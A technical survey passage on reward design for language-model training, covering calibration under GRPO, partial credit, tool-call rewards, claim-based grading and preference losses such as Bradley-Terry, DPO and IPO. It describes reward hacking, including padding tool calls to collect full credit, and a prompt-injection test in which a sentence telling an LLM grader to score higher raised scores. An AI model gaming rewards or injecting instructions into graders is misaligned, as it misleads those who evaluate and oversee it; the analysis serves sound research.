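The last term disappears if the reward is changed slightly, to correctness minus the probability with which the model gives that answer. Training changes each q(a) in proportion to the reward for a, so the overall update follows the gradient of q(a*) − ½ Σ q(a)², which is half the Brier score. For the three years, the average reward for an answer is the probability the model believes it has of being correct, minus how often the model gives it. If the model always says 1912, that answer gets 0.5 − 1 = −0.5, while 1913 would get 0.3. The updates stop when the model gives the three years with frequencies 0.5, 0.3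 and 0.2, matching its beliefs.

The subtracted number has to be the model's actual sampling probability, and training has to treat it as fixed. If the model instead wrote the number in its answer, its average reward would be p − q, and it would score highest by always stating 0%.

Matching frequencies to beliefs lowers the accuracy of a single sample, though a majority vote over many samples still picks 1912. Fan therefore brings the concentrating term back near the end of training. So far he has tested the method only in simulations. In one, the method had a 97.8% chance of getting at least one of 16 samples right, compared with 86.6% for GRPO.

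### How the training algorithm can undo a proper reward

Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, found that when GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, it can turn a proper reward into one that favours extreme forecasts. GRPO also subtracts the group's average reward, which is harmless.

Suppose an event has a probability of 0.8, and the model samples a group of two forecasts, 0.8 and 0.9. Each forecast's reward is its negative Brier penalty.

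| | Event happens (80%) | Event doesn't happen (20%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for 0.8 | −0.04 | −0.64 | −0.16 |
| Reward for 0.9 | −0.01 | −0.81 | −0.17 |
| Signal for 0.9, average subtracted | +0.015 | −0.085 | −0.005 |
| Signal for 0.9, also divided | +1 | −1 | +0.6 |

The honest forecast has the higher average reward, so subtracting the group's mean reward, without any further scaling, correctly gives the exaggerated forecast of 0.9 a negative signal on average. The exaggerated forecast usually scores slightly higher than the honest one but occasionally scores much lower. With two outputs, dividing by the standard deviation makes every win and loss the same size, so only their frequency matters. GRPO is then equivalent to a contest that rewards only the winner, which encourages exaggeration for the same reason.

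In larger groups the effect depends on where the forecasts lie. Let σ₁ be the standard deviation of the group's rewards if the event happens and σ₀ the one if it doesn't. Training then behaves roughly as if the two outcomes had probabilities in the ratio

p/σ₁ : (1 − p)/σ₀

When the forecasts cluster closely around m, σ₁ and σ₀ are in the ratio (1 − m) : m for any smooth, strictly proper score. The target that training aims at is therefore

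pm / (pm + (1 − p)(1 − m))

With p = 0.8 and forecasts clustered at the honest value, the target is 0.94. Once the forecasts reach 0.94, the target rises to 0.98. The process can settle only at 0 or 1, and any belief above one half leads to a forecast of 1.

Bereket and Leskovec observed this. In a simulation with 20 kinds of event, GRPO with a logarithmic reward drove every forecast to the lowest or highest value allowed, giving a calibration error of 0.239, compared with 0.002 without the division. They then trained a four-billion-parameter Qwen model on real experimental results to predict whether suppressing a gene would strongly affect a cell. The error was 0.292 with the division and 0.036 without it. PPO and RLOO, two other algorithms that don't divide, did about as well as GRPO without the division.

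Accuracy hardly changed in either experiment, because an exaggerated forecast is usually still on the right side of 50%. A developer who monitors only accuracy would miss the exaggeration.

Ye and colleagues extended the analysis to events with several outcomes. Training again behaves as if each outcome's probability were divided by the standard deviation of the rewards under that outcome, and the results rescaled to add up to one. Depending on how the group's forecasts vary, this can sharpen the forecast, flatten it or shift probability from one outcome to another, so overconfidence isn't the only possible symptom. In their training runs, dividing by the standard deviation made the probabilities worse and left the accuracy of the top outcome largely unchanged.

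Damani, Puri, Tan, Turtel and their colleagues all trained without the division, so their results don't show that the same rewards would work under standard GRPO. Turtel and colleagues also left out the usual penalty for drifting from the original model. Training with that penalty balances accurate probabilities against similarity to the original model, so if the original is overconfident, the penalty pulls the forecasts back towards overconfidence.

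## Giving credit for the parts of a structured answer

Many answers have parts that a grader can mark separately, such as the fields of a form, the arguments of a software call or the claims in a paragraph. Credit for each part can favour a combination to which the model assigns zero probability. Some error formulas for single numbers similarly favour an estimate to which the model assigns zero probability.

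### Fields that have to fit together

Suppose a form asks for the city and country of a composer's birth. The model assigns a probability of 0.40 to Vienna, Austria, 0.35 to Munich, Germany, and 0.25 to Berlin, Germany. One grader gives half a point for each correct field. Another gives one point if both fields are correct and nothing otherwise. The table shows the expected rewards, with the best in bold.

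| Answer | Credit per field | All-or-nothing credit |
|---|---|---|
| Vienna, Germany | **0.500** | 0 |
| Munich, Germany | 0.475 | 0.35 |
| Berlin, Germany | 0.425 | 0.25 |
| Vienna, Austria | 0.400 | **0.40** |

When each field earns credit separately, the answer with the highest expected score fills each field with its most probable value. For example, if Vienna is the most likely city, at 0.40, and Germany is the most likely country, at 0.60, that answer is "Vienna, Germany", which cannot be right as a whole.

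*On label dependence and loss minimization in multi-label classification* (Dembczyński, Waegeman and colleagues, 2012) worked out the general case for tasks where a model marks each of m labels as present or absent. *Hamming loss* is the share of labels marked wrongly, and *subset 0/1 loss* is 1 unless every label is right. The best answer under Hamming loss sets each label by its own probability, while the best answer under subset 0/1 loss is the most probable combination of all m labels.

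The same answer minimises both expected losses if the labels are independent given the model's information, because the most probable combination then consists of the most probable label for each part. This also holds if one combination has a probability of at least one half, since each of its labels must then be at least that probable. The losses can therefore conflict only if no combination reaches one half and the model's uncertainty about one part depends on another.

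When there is a conflict, it can be large. Dembczyński and colleagues prove that the best answer under Hamming loss can be almost 0.5 less likely to be entirely right than the most probable combination. In the example, the gap is 0.40. The most probable combination can also get a larger share of labels wrong than the best answer under Hamming loss, by a margin that approaches (m − 2)/(m + 2) for m labels, or two thirds with ten labels. *On the Bayes-optimality of F-measure maximizers* (2013) shows that the most probable combination can do badly under F1 too. The conflict is less of a concern with few labels. *Multi-label classification* (2020) proves that training on Hamming loss also limits subset loss, though the limit loosens as the number of labels grows.

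Scoring each field separately is reasonable if the fields are used separately, as when people use a database to count births by country. If users act on the whole record, the designer can add a bonus b for getting every field right. "Munich, Germany" overtakes "Vienna, Germany" in expected score once b exceeds about 0.07, and "Vienna, Austria" scores highest once b exceeds 1.5.

Another option is to *gate* the credit by giving the half point for the second field only if the first is also right. The expected reward is then half the probability that the first field is right plus half the probability that both are. An impossible combination earns nothing for the second field, so the model always does better by choosing a second field that fits the first. The order of the fields still matters, because the best answer is "Munich, Germany" (expected reward 0.475) when the country comes first and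 "Vienna, Austria" (0.40) when the city does.

### Training on the parts of a tool call

A call to a software tool has a tool name, parameter names and parameter values. *ToolRL* (Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues, 2025) gives credit for all three. Its reward adds the overlap between the predicted and reference tool names, the overlap in parameter names for each reference call, and one point for each correct value. It then divides this sum by the highest possible total and rescales the result to run from −3 to 3.

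They also tried three stricter versions on small models. The table shows overall accuracy on the Berkeley Function Call Leaderboard, a test of tool use.

| What earns credit | Qwen 1.5B | Qwen 3B | Llama 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap in names, and each right value | 46.2% | 53.0% | 44.1% |
| Exact sets of names, and each right value | 40.7% | 52.1% | 39.8% |
| Exact tool names, and all of a call's parameters together | 37.7% | 51.4% | 38.6% |
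| The whole answer only | 36.7% | 51.4% | 36.0% |

Finer credit generally gave better results, although the differences were small for the Qwen model with three billion parameters. For the smallest model, a large part of the gain came from requests that none of the available tools could serve. It recognised 56% of these after training with the finest credit and 12% with the strictest. In one category that tests whether calls are correctly written, the two versions scored 78.0% and 76.4%. The experiment measured how well the models learned, but didn't test whether they combined incompatible fields when unsure.

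The formula also lets a model pad its answer with extra calls to the same tool. It compares sets of tool names, so repeating a tool doesn't lower the score, and it matches each reference call with the best predicted one. A model that is unsure whether a user means Paris in France or Paris in Texas can request the weather for both and get full credit.

Another fault, described in *MATCH* (Liu, Yin and colleagues, 2026), is that if the credits are simply added, a call to the wrong tool can earn credit for arguments that happen to match. The paper's gated reward gives 0.4 for the right tool, another 0.3 if the parameter names are also exactly right, and the final 0.3 if all the values are right too. How much undeserved credit the additive reward gives may depend on the implementation, since *ToolSample* (2025) uses a similar reward but describes giving credit for parameter names only when the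 tool is right.

Liu and colleagues compared three rewards on a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model, using the same 4,000 training examples.

| Reward | API-Bank | Berkeley leaderboard |
|---|---|---|
| Gated | 66.7% | 59.6% |
| Additive | 64.3% | 57.7% |
| All-or-nothing | 60.5% | 53.9% |

Also selecting training examples by difficulty did not change the order. The gaps between the gated and additive rewards are only about two points here, and are reported without margins of error. The gated reward also marks parameters more strictly, so the gate may not explain the whole difference. It ignores surplus calls altogether, so it leaves even more room for padding than the additive reward does.

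### When a vague answer pays

A model can also hedge by giving a less specific answer. Suppose it has to identify a tree from a photograph, and the grader gives 0.5 for the right genus and 1 for the right species. Let G be the probability of the genus and s the probability of its likeliest species. Naming the genus earns 0.5 × G on average. If a wrong species earns nothing, naming the species earns s, so the specific answer pays when

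s/G > 0.5

Suppose naming the right species earns 1 point, naming only the right genus earns 0.5, and naming the wrong species or genus earns 0. If a model assigns a 90% probability to a tree being an oak and 50% to it being an English oak, the expected score is 0.50 for answering "English oak" and 0.45 for answering "oak". If the probability of an English oak is only 40%, the expected score for "English oak" falls to 0.40, so "oak" is the better answer.

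The credit for the genus is also the threshold for naming a species. A designer who wants the model to name a species only when that species has at least 80% of the genus's probability can give 0.8 credit for the genus. The drawback is that a model that already knows the genus can gain only 0.2 more by working out the species.

The threshold disappears if a wrong species still earns the credit for its genus, which may seem only fair. Naming the species then earns s + 0.5(G − s), or 0.5G + 0.5s, which is never less than the genus alone would earn. More generally, if the genus earns g and a wrong species in the right genus earns w, naming the species pays when

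s/G > (g − w)/(1 − w)

A wrong species must therefore earn less than the bare genus if the designer wants the model to be vague when it is unsure.

The same method works with more levels. Credits of 0.25 for the family, 0.5 for the genus and 1 for the species make a more specific answer worth giving when it has more than half the probability of the group above it. But the best answer overall has the highest product of credit and probability, and it may lie outside the most likely genus. If six oak species have a probability of 10% each and one beech species has 40%, "oak" earns 0.30 on average and the beech species earns 0.40, so the model should name the beech species even though the tree is more likely an oak.

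Teachers face the same choice when they mark exams. Hartline's *Mechanism Design for the Classroom* (2023) lists joint work with Chen and Zoeter on partial credit that encourages precise answers.

### Numbers and ordered levels

Partial credit for a number usually depends on its distance from the truth, and the formula affects which estimate is best. Suppose a model is estimating how long a repair will take, and it assigns probability 0.40 to 10 days, 0.25 to 20 days and 0.35 to 60 days.

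- Squared error favours the mean, 30 days, for the same reason that the Brier score favours the honest probability.
- Absolute error favours the median, 20 days. Raising the estimate by a day adds a day of error if the truth is lower and removes one if the truth is higher, so the best estimate has at most half the probability on either side.
- Full credit within a fixed tolerance favours whichever window holds the most probability. With a tolerance of two days, any estimate from 8 to 12 earns 0.40. With five days, the best estimate is 15, which covers both 10 and 20 and earns 0.65.

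The model gives no probability to 30 or 15 days. Either number can be an honest answer to a question that asks for the quantity it represents, but a user who expects the most likely duration would misread it. The prompt should therefore name the quantity that the reward favours, such as the median.

Percentage error adds a bias toward low estimates because it divides the error by the true value. A 10-day error counts six times as much when the true value is 10 days as when it is 60. In the example, this lowers the best estimate from 20 days to 10.

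A range can show the uncertainty that a single number hides. If the model earns credit whenever the truth falls inside its range, the best range is as wide as the format allows. The *interval score* prevents this by penalising width as well as misses. For a range from l to u that should contain the truth with probability 1 − α, the penalty is

(u − l) + (2/α) × (distance from the truth to the range)

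The distance is zero if the truth lies inside the range. For an 80% range, α is 0.2, so each day by which the range misses adds as much to the penalty as ten days of width. Raising u by a day adds 1 to the penalty for width and reduces the penalty for missing, on average, by 10 times the probability that the truth lies above u. Raising u therefore lowers the expected penalty as long as that probability exceeds 10%. The same reasoning applies to the lower end, so the best range runs from the 10th to the 90th percentile. For the repair, that is 10 to 60 days.

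Ordered levels, such as mild, moderate and severe, also need care. A grader might give one point for the correct level and half a point for an answer one level off. If a model assigns a probability of 0.45 to mild, 0.10 to moderate and 0.45 to severe, answering "moderate" earns 0.55 points on average, while "mild" or "severe" earns 0.50. The scoring therefore favours the median level, even though the model assigns a 90% probability to that answer being wrong.

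If the model gives a probability for each level, the *ranked probability score* can give credit for near misses without this problem. For each boundary between levels, the grader adds up the probabilities the model gave to the levels below it, then squares the difference between that sum and the outcome, which is 1 if the true level is below the boundary and 0 if not. The score is the sum of these squared differences. Each one is a Brier penalty for a yes-or-no question, so honest probabilities give the lowest expected penalty at every boundary.

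Suppose the true level is mild. The forecasts (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and (0.6, 0.1, 0.3) have the same ordinary Brier penalty, 0.26. Their ranked probability scores differ, at 0.17 and 0.25, because the second forecast puts more probability on the level farthest from the truth.

Waghmare and Ziegel describe a continuous version for numbers, which sums the Brier penalty over every possible threshold. It is the most popular score for such forecasts in meteorology. When the forecast is a single number, the score equals the absolute error.

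### Free text as a list of claims

Free text has no separate fields to score, but a language model can turn it into a list of claims. Wu and Hartline (2024), in *Elicitation GPT*, developed this method for peer grading, where students review each other's homework and an instructor's review serves as the truth. The model first summarises the instructor's reviews of one assignment into a list of points, such as whether the base case of a proof is correct. It then marks each point as true or false in each instructor review, which gives a base rate for the point. Finally, it marks the student's review in the same way, using "unknown" for anything the student doesn't mention, and a fixed formula compares the student's marks with the instructor's.

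One such formula is the V-shaped rule from Li, Hartline and colleagues (2022), in *Optimization of Scoring Rules*, who designed it to reward people for gathering information. If a claim is true of 20% of submissions, the rule gives these scores:

| Student's review | Claim is true | Claim is false |
|---|---|---|
| States that it is true | 1 | 0.375 |
| States that it is false | 0 | 0.625 |
| Doesn't mention it | 0.5 | 0.5 |

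A student who knows the truth scores highest by stating it. For a student who knows only the base rate, all three options average 0.5, so guessing does not change the expected score.

The rule works less well for beliefs in between. At a belief of 30%, stating that the claim is true earns 0.56 on average, more than silence does, although the claim is probably false. Wu and Hartline exclude such cases by assuming that a student either knows the truth or knows nothing beyond the base rate, which they found consistent with their data, but a language model can easily hold a belief of 30%. A designer could instead give 1 for a right statement, −3 for a wrong one and 0 for silence. The model would then do best by asserting a claim when its belief is above 75%, denying it when its belief is below 25% and leaving it out in between.

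Marking claims separately can also bring back the problem of "Vienna, Germany", because each claim earns its own credit even if the claims can't all be true together.

Wu and Hartline tested their method with GPT-4 on 628 reviews from three university courses. They ranked the students by average review score and compared this ranking with their overall course grades. The table shows the rank correlations for the version that agreed most consistently with the instructors' scores and course grades. This version counts only the two topics with the most points.

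| Course | Claim-based score | Score directly from GPT-4 | Instructor's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithms, first class (23 students) | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| Algorithms, second class (24 students) | 0.63 | 0.46 | 0.48 |
| Mechanism design (12 students) | 0.59 | 0.43 | 0.47 |

The classes are small, and the table shows one of four versions. In the second class, the two versions that counted every topic reached only 0.23 and 0.27. In both algorithms classes, the claim-based score also agreed less well with the instructor's own scores than GPT-4's direct score did.

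The claim-based method's main advantage is that it resists manipulation. When Wu and Hartline added a sentence to each review telling the grader to score slightly higher, GPT-4's direct scores rose by 0.10 to 0.14 on a scale from 0 to 1, even though the prompt warned of such tricks. They prove that under the claim-based method, a student who hasn't looked at the homework can't score higher on average than they would by answering "I don't know", however badly the judging model misreads the review. This is because the student's text can't depend on a truth the student hasn't seen, and marks chosen without that information can't beat the base rate on average.

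Students who do know something need a stronger guarantee. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Aligned Textual Scoring Rules*, state that honest answers still score best on average if the judging model misreads each mark less than half the time and reads the instructor's reviews correctly. The V-shaped rule allows this much error because a right statement scores as far above the 0.5 for silence as a wrong one scores below it. Other proper scores can allow much less. Suppose the score is 1 minus the Brier penalty, and silence counts as stating the base rate of 20%. If the judging model reverses 10% of denials, a student who knows that a claim is false does better by staying silent, which earns 0.96, than by honestly denying the claim, which earns 0.90 on average.

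This condition is harder to meet when training a language model than when marking homework, because training reinforces any phrasing that the judging model misreads in the writer's favour. A judge with a low average error rate could still misread one such phrasing most of the time. Neither Wu and Hartline nor Lu and colleagues trained a model on these scores.

Lu and colleagues also adjusted the scores for each claim to match an instructor's preferences as closely as possible. They required that, for every claim, someone who knows the truth does best by stating it, and someone who knows only the base rate does at least as well by leaving the claim out. On reviews from the two algorithms classes, the adjusted scores had a correlation of 0.72 with the instructor's score for each review, compared with 0.29 for the average of V-shaped scores. With about 23 reviews per assignment and six adjustable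 numbers per claim, part of that improvement could be overfitting.

Averaging over a long list of claims also weakens the incentive to make an effort. Li and colleagues show that if effort has a one-in-n chance of revealing the truth about each of n points, the gain from effort shrinks in proportion to 1/n. Scoring only the point on which the student expects to do best keeps the gain from vanishing. In tests by Lu and colleagues, however, scores from that method had a correlation of 0.21 with the instructor's scores, lower than the correlation for averaging.

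## Training on pairwise comparisons with the Bradley-Terry loss

Marking a text claim by claim works only if someone knows which claims are true. Advice, essays and jokes have no answer key, so developers show people two answers to the same prompt and ask which is better. A model trained on these choices in effect estimates the probability that a rater prefers one answer to the other. The Bradley-Terry loss is a proper score for that probability when there are only two answers, but the estimate can be badly wrong when three or more answers are scored on one scale.

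### Where developers use the loss

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first use these choices to train a *reward model*, usually a language model that gives each answer a single number. They then train the main model to produce high-scoring answers, with a penalty for drifting away from the original model. *Direct preference optimisation* (DPO), which dates from 2023, skips the separate reward model. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, write out both losses, which have the same form. In DPO, the score of an answer y is

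τ × log(π(y) / π_ref(y))

Here π(y) is the probability that the model in training gives answer y, π_ref(y) is the original model's probability of giving it, and τ is the strength of the drift penalty. Training therefore raises an answer's score by making the answer more likely than it was at the start.

### A proper score for a single pair

In the Bradley-Terry model, the probability that a rater prefers A to B depends only on the difference between their scores, d = r_A − r_B:

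σ(d) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d))

This is the two-item case of the Plackett-Luce model of whole rankings, as Nagpal (2025), in *Preference Models assume Proportional Hazards of Utilities*, points out. The loss for one comparison is the logarithmic score, with σ(d) as the stated probability that the rater picks A. If a share p of raters prefers A, the average loss is

−p log σ(d) − (1 − p) log(1 − σ(d))

The slope of log σ(d) is 1 − σ(d), and the slope of log(1 − σ(d)) is −σ(d). The slope of the average loss is therefore

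−p(1 − σ(d)) + (1 − p)σ(d) = σ(d) − p

Training raises d while the predicted share is too low and lowers it while the share is too high. The only resting point is σ(d) = p, which means

d = log(p / (1 − p))

This difference is the *log-odds* of the share. A 55% share gives a difference of 0.20, a 70% share gives 0.85, and a 99% share gives 4.60. For one pair, the loss is strictly proper.

Unlike the Bradley-Terry loss, a hinge loss recovers which response most raters prefer, but not the share who prefer it. The loss is max(0, 1 − d) when the rater picks A and max(0, 1 + d) when the rater picks B. For d between −1 and 1, the average loss is 1 − (2p − 1)d. If most raters prefer A, this average falls until d reaches 1. Beyond that point, only the raters who picked B add to the loss, and their contribution keeps rising. The best difference is therefore 1 whether 51% or 99% of raters prefer A.

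An accurate reward model doesn't ensure that the final model gives each answer as often as that answer wins comparisons. With a drift penalty of strength τ, the best policy multiplies the original model's odds of A against B by e^(d/τ), where d is A's reward minus B's. If A wins 70% of comparisons with B and the original model gives both equally often, the best policy gives A 70% of the time when τ is 1 and 99.98% of the time when τ is 0.1.

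### What a 70% share leaves out

A difference of 0.85 can come from two different groups of raters. In one, 70% firmly prefer A and 30% firmly prefer B. In the other, every rater is unsure and picks A 70% of the time. Always answering A would disappoint 30% of the first group but hardly anyone in the second.

If each rater makes only one comparison, an even split between opposed groups looks the same as general indifference. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) describes research showing that, under mild conditions, two comparisons per rater are enough to recover the mix of rater types. In the 70% example, firm raters would give matching answers to two closely similar questions every time, but unsure raters would do so only 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of the time.

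If the split is firm, offering several answers may be better than choosing one. *Asymptotic Universal Alignment* (Cai and Zheng, 2026) proves that a suitably trained model can produce k answers such that a random user prefers at least one of them to any rival model's single answer with probability at least k/(k + 1). It also proves that no method can guarantee a higher probability in general.

The share of raters who prefer an answer also doesn't show how strongly they prefer it. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, imagine a chatbot that advises on college admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, a form of US aid for low-income students. If 80% prefer an answer that leaves out the grants, that answer scores 1.39 higher, however badly the other 20% need the information.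 Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method using only comparisons can always rank answers correctly by their average value to raters.

They call a rater's income in this example *hidden context*, meaning anything that affects the choices but is missing from the reward model's input. They propose a reward model that outputs a range of possible scores for each answer. They tested it on a dataset in which raters judged half the pairs on helpfulness and half on harmlessness. They also gave the models pairs of safe and harmful answers to jailbreak prompts, which are written to get around safety training. An ordinary reward model scored the harmful answer higher on 25.1% of these prompts. One version of the new model did so on 32.1% when they used its average scores, but on 13.4% when they scored each answer by the lowest 1% of its range. The improvement therefore came from scoring disputed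 answers cautiously. The new model's accuracy on helpfulness was 66.2%, against 68.2% for the ordinary model.

### Three answers on one scale

Suppose 55% of raters rank three answers in the order A, B, C and the other 45% rank them B, C, A. Raters compare each pair equally often. A then beats each of the other two answers 55% of the time, and B always beats C.

No set of scores can match these shares, because B and C would need equal scores for A to beat them equally often, but every rater prefers B to C. The Bradley-Terry model is therefore misspecified here, and training finds the closest fit. At that fit, the slopes of the loss from each answer's two comparisons cancel, so the fit matches each answer's total wins but not the share for each pair. The totals are 0.55 + 0.55 = 1.10 for A, 0.45 + 1 = 1.45 for B and 0.45 for C. With A's score set to 0, the solution is about 0.53 for B and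 −0.99 for C.

| Comparison | True share | Fitted share |
|---|---|---|
| A preferred to B | 55% | 37% |
| A preferred to C | 55% | 73% |
| B preferred to C | 100% | 82% |

The fitted model puts B above A with a probability of about 0.63, although 55% of raters prefer A.

An answer's average share of wins is its *Borda count*, after an eighteenth-century voting rule. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the Bradley-Terry loss always ranks answers by Borda count, given unlimited data, evenly sampled pairs and a free score for each answer. Halpern and colleagues give a short proof. At the best fit, the predicted wins of an answer with score t equal its actual wins:

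Σ σ(t − r_z) = actual wins

The sum is over all answers z, and each answer's comparison with itself counts as half a win. The left side is the same increasing function of t for every answer, so an answer with more wins must have a higher score.

B may still be the better answer to give, because nobody ranks it last, while 45% of raters rank A last. Halpern and colleagues explain that the Borda count favours broadly acceptable answers over divisive ones, and that critics think this rewards blandness. But even a designer who is happy to see B first can't read the 63% as the share of raters who prefer B to A.

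The order also depends on which pairs raters see. *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) makes this point about RLHF in general. If nobody compares B with C, the Bradley-Terry model fits the comparisons exactly and ranks A first. If raters compare all three pairs, A ties with B only when raters compare A with B 4.5 times as often as each of the other pairs.

C is directly below B in both rankings, so it could be a slightly worse paraphrase of B. Including C moves B above A. Halpern and colleagues describe a correction that gives less weight to answers with many near-copies. Its proof assumes that preference shares change smoothly with the text, so raters must split almost evenly between nearly identical answers. The proof therefore doesn't cover a paraphrase that everyone likes a little less than the original.

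### When the scores overrule every rater

The fitted scores in the example keep B above C, as every rater does. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) proves that when the score is a weighted sum of an answer's features, the fit can rank one answer above another even if every rater prefers the second. It also shows that the scores can contradict the majority on some pairs even when another weighted sum would agree with the majority on every pair. Both failures can occur with a wide class of convex losses, including the Bradley-Terry and hinge losses.

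*Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) explains the first failure using a single rater and a limit on the overall size of the weights. Suppose three answers have the features (1, 0), (0, 0) and (−0.01, 0.01), and the rater values the second feature ten times as much as the first. The rater likes the first answer best and slightly prefers the third to the second. Two of the three comparisons involve the first answer, which differs from the others almost entirely in the first feature. The loss is therefore lowest when nearly all the weight goes to that feature, which gives the third answer a lower score than the second. When raters disagree, the loss itself can limit the weights, because a large score difference on a disputed pair increases the loss whichever answer it favours.

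Real reward models are usually more flexible, since developers often train the features along with the weights. But Hollender and Kraiczy prove that a model can still contradict unanimous preferences when its score is a polynomial of any fixed degree or comes from a small neural network with bounded weights. They show that weighted sums do follow unanimous preferences in an idealised setting where the compared answers differ equally often in every direction and by the same amount, which suggests choosing comparisons more carefully.

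*Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy, 2026) instead adds penalties for contradicting unanimous or majority preferences. On a real dataset with labels from individual raters, the resulting weighted sums contradicted such preferences 16% less often than sums trained with the Bradley-Terry loss, but they still contradicted some.

Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, defend RLHF by pointing out that usually only one rater labels each pair. In such data, an answer that wins all its comparisons gets the highest score, if scores are free to vary. However, one rater's choice can differ from the majority's. If a different random rater labels each pair in the example, A wins both its comparisons only 30% of the time, while B wins both of its comparisons 45% of the time.

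When several raters label each pair, Xiao and colleagues propose training on the majority's choice alone. This ranks answers by how many pairwise majority votes they win, so A comes first in the example. However, a 51% majority and a unanimous vote produce the same label, so the model can no longer learn what share of raters preferred each answer. Ge and colleagues also prove that, for weighted sums, any method that uses only majority choices must sometimes contradict a unanimous preference.

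Another defence of RLHF rests on how useful its answers are on average. *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* concludes that RLHF can come close to the best possible average when the compared answers come from the same distribution as the original model's outputs. The shortfall is moderate unless the two distributions differ greatly. This result doesn't make the fitted shares accurate, but it suggests that disagreement among raters seldom makes the final model's answers much less useful on average.

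### Unanimous comparisons and runaway scores

If every rater prefers A to B, p is 1 and the slope of the loss is σ(d) − 1. This is negative for every finite d, so the loss keeps falling as A's score rises relative to B's. In the three-answer example, the gap between B and C stays finite only because C sometimes beats A and A sometimes beats B.

Raters are often unanimous when only a few compare each pair of answers. If 80% of all raters would prefer A, three random raters all pick it 51% of the time, and a single label is always unanimous. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues show that when the labels are unanimous, DPO's best policy never gives the rejected answer, however strong the drift penalty. They argue that RLHF is more robust in practice because developers regularise the reward model, which keeps its scores finite. DPO has no separate reward model to regularise.

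Their remedy is *identity preference optimisation* (IPO). Let h be the log-ratio log(π/π_ref) of the preferred answer minus that of the rejected one. The loss for one comparison is

(h − 1/(2τ))²

If a share p prefers A, the best gap in A's favour is h = (p − ½)/τ, which never exceeds 1/(2τ). Substituting q = ½ + τh turns the loss into (1 − q)²/τ², which is the Brier penalty for stating q, multiplied by a constant. IPO therefore recovers the share for a single pair, as the logarithmic loss does, but keeps the gap bounded. The table gives the best h for τ = 0.1.

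| Share preferring A | DPO | IPO |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 8.5 | 2.0 |
| 99% | 46 | 4.9 |
| 100% | No limit | 5.0 |

A drawback of the bound is that it limits how much training can correct the original model. A gap of 5 changes the odds between two answers by a factor of about 148. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) shows that if the original model makes the rejected answer more likely than the preferred one by more than that factor, the rejected answer remains more likely even after a perfect IPO fit.

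IPO also controls only the ratios between answers that raters compared. *The Importance of Online Data* (2024) proves that a model can minimise the IPO loss and still drift without limit towards answers missing from the data. With three answers, the gaps that minimise the IPO loss follow the differences in average win rate, so B still gains more than A in the example.

### Raters who misreport their preferences

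A model minimizes a proper loss by reporting the shares in its data, but the loss gives raters no reason to label honestly. In the three-answer example, the raters who prefer A can gain by lying about B and C. If all of these raters, 55% of the total, claim to rank the answers A, C, B, the total for B falls from 1.45 to 0.90 and the total for C rises from 0.45 to 1.00, so A comes first with an unchanged 1.10. Slightly more than 35% of all raters would have to do this to change the winner, so a lone rater would have little influence here.

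Methods that learn a separate reward function for each rater and then combine them can be more fragile. A method is *strategyproof* if no rater can gain by misreporting, whatever the others do. Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, show that two existing methods of this kind aren't strategyproof. They also show that, in the worst case, one dishonest rater can make the final model almost worthless to the group by exaggerating a preference about a feature that nobody cares about.

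Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that with k raters, any strategyproof method can, in the worst case, achieve no more than 1/k of the best possible average value. Their proof uses the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem from voting theory, under which a strategyproof rule must either always follow one fixed voter or always choose between the same two options. Either kind of rule can give most raters poor results.

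As a compromise, they estimate each rater's feature weights separately and use the median for each feature. If three raters give a feature weights of 2, 3 and 7, changing the 7 to 70 moves the mean from 4 to 25 but leaves the median at 3. The method also chooses answers cautiously where the estimates are uncertain. It isn't fully strategyproof, but the most a rater can gain by misreporting shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of comparisons per rater, if the comparisons cover the range of possible answers. The guarantee also assumes the model can adjust each feature independently, which may be unrealistic for text, since making an answer more thorough usually makes it longer.

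## Training on whole rankings

Raters often put several answers in order instead of choosing between two, and some developers train on these rankings. If a model predicts a single ranking and gets partial credit for coming close, the best prediction depends on how closeness is measured. Under one common measure, the best prediction can be an order to which the model assigns zero probability. If the model instead gives probabilities for rankings, the standard loss is a proper score, but the standard formula for those probabilities can't represent many distributions, so an honest report is sometimes impossible.

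### Credit for a nearly correct ranking

In the earlier example, 55% of raters rank three answers A, B, C and 45% rank them B, C, A. Suppose a model has learned these shares and must predict one randomly chosen rater's ranking. Its belief assigns probability 0.55 to A, B, C; 0.45 to B, C, A; and zero to the other four orders.

The grader might give credit only for an exact match. It might instead use *Kendall's distance*, which counts the pairs of items that the two rankings put in opposite orders. It could also add up the squared gaps between each item's places in the two rankings. The table gives the average result for three predictions, with the best in bold. The remaining orders all put C above B and do worse on both distances.

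| Prediction | Chance of exact match | Kendall's distance | Squared rank differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | **0.55** | **0.90** | 2.70 |
| B, A, C | 0 | 1.00 | **2.00** |
| B, C, A | 0.45 | 1.10 | 3.30 |

If the rater's ranking is B, C, A, the prediction A, B, C misplaces A by two places and the others by one, so its squared differences add up to 4 + 1 + 1 = 6. Its average score is 0.45 × 6 = 2.70. The prediction B, A, C is never right, but it always has two items out of place by one, so it scores 2 whichever ranking occurs. This compromise has the best average because squaring penalizes large errors so heavily.

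Each measure has its own general rule.

- Exact match favours the most probable ranking.
- Kendall's distance favours the ranking with the fewest expected pairwise contradictions. The average distance is a sum over pairs, and each pair contributes the probability that the true ranking reverses it. If following the likelier order for every pair produces a consistent ranking, that ranking is best.
- Squared rank differences favour sorting by average rank. In the example, the average ranks are 1.90 for A, 1.55 for B and 2.55 for C.
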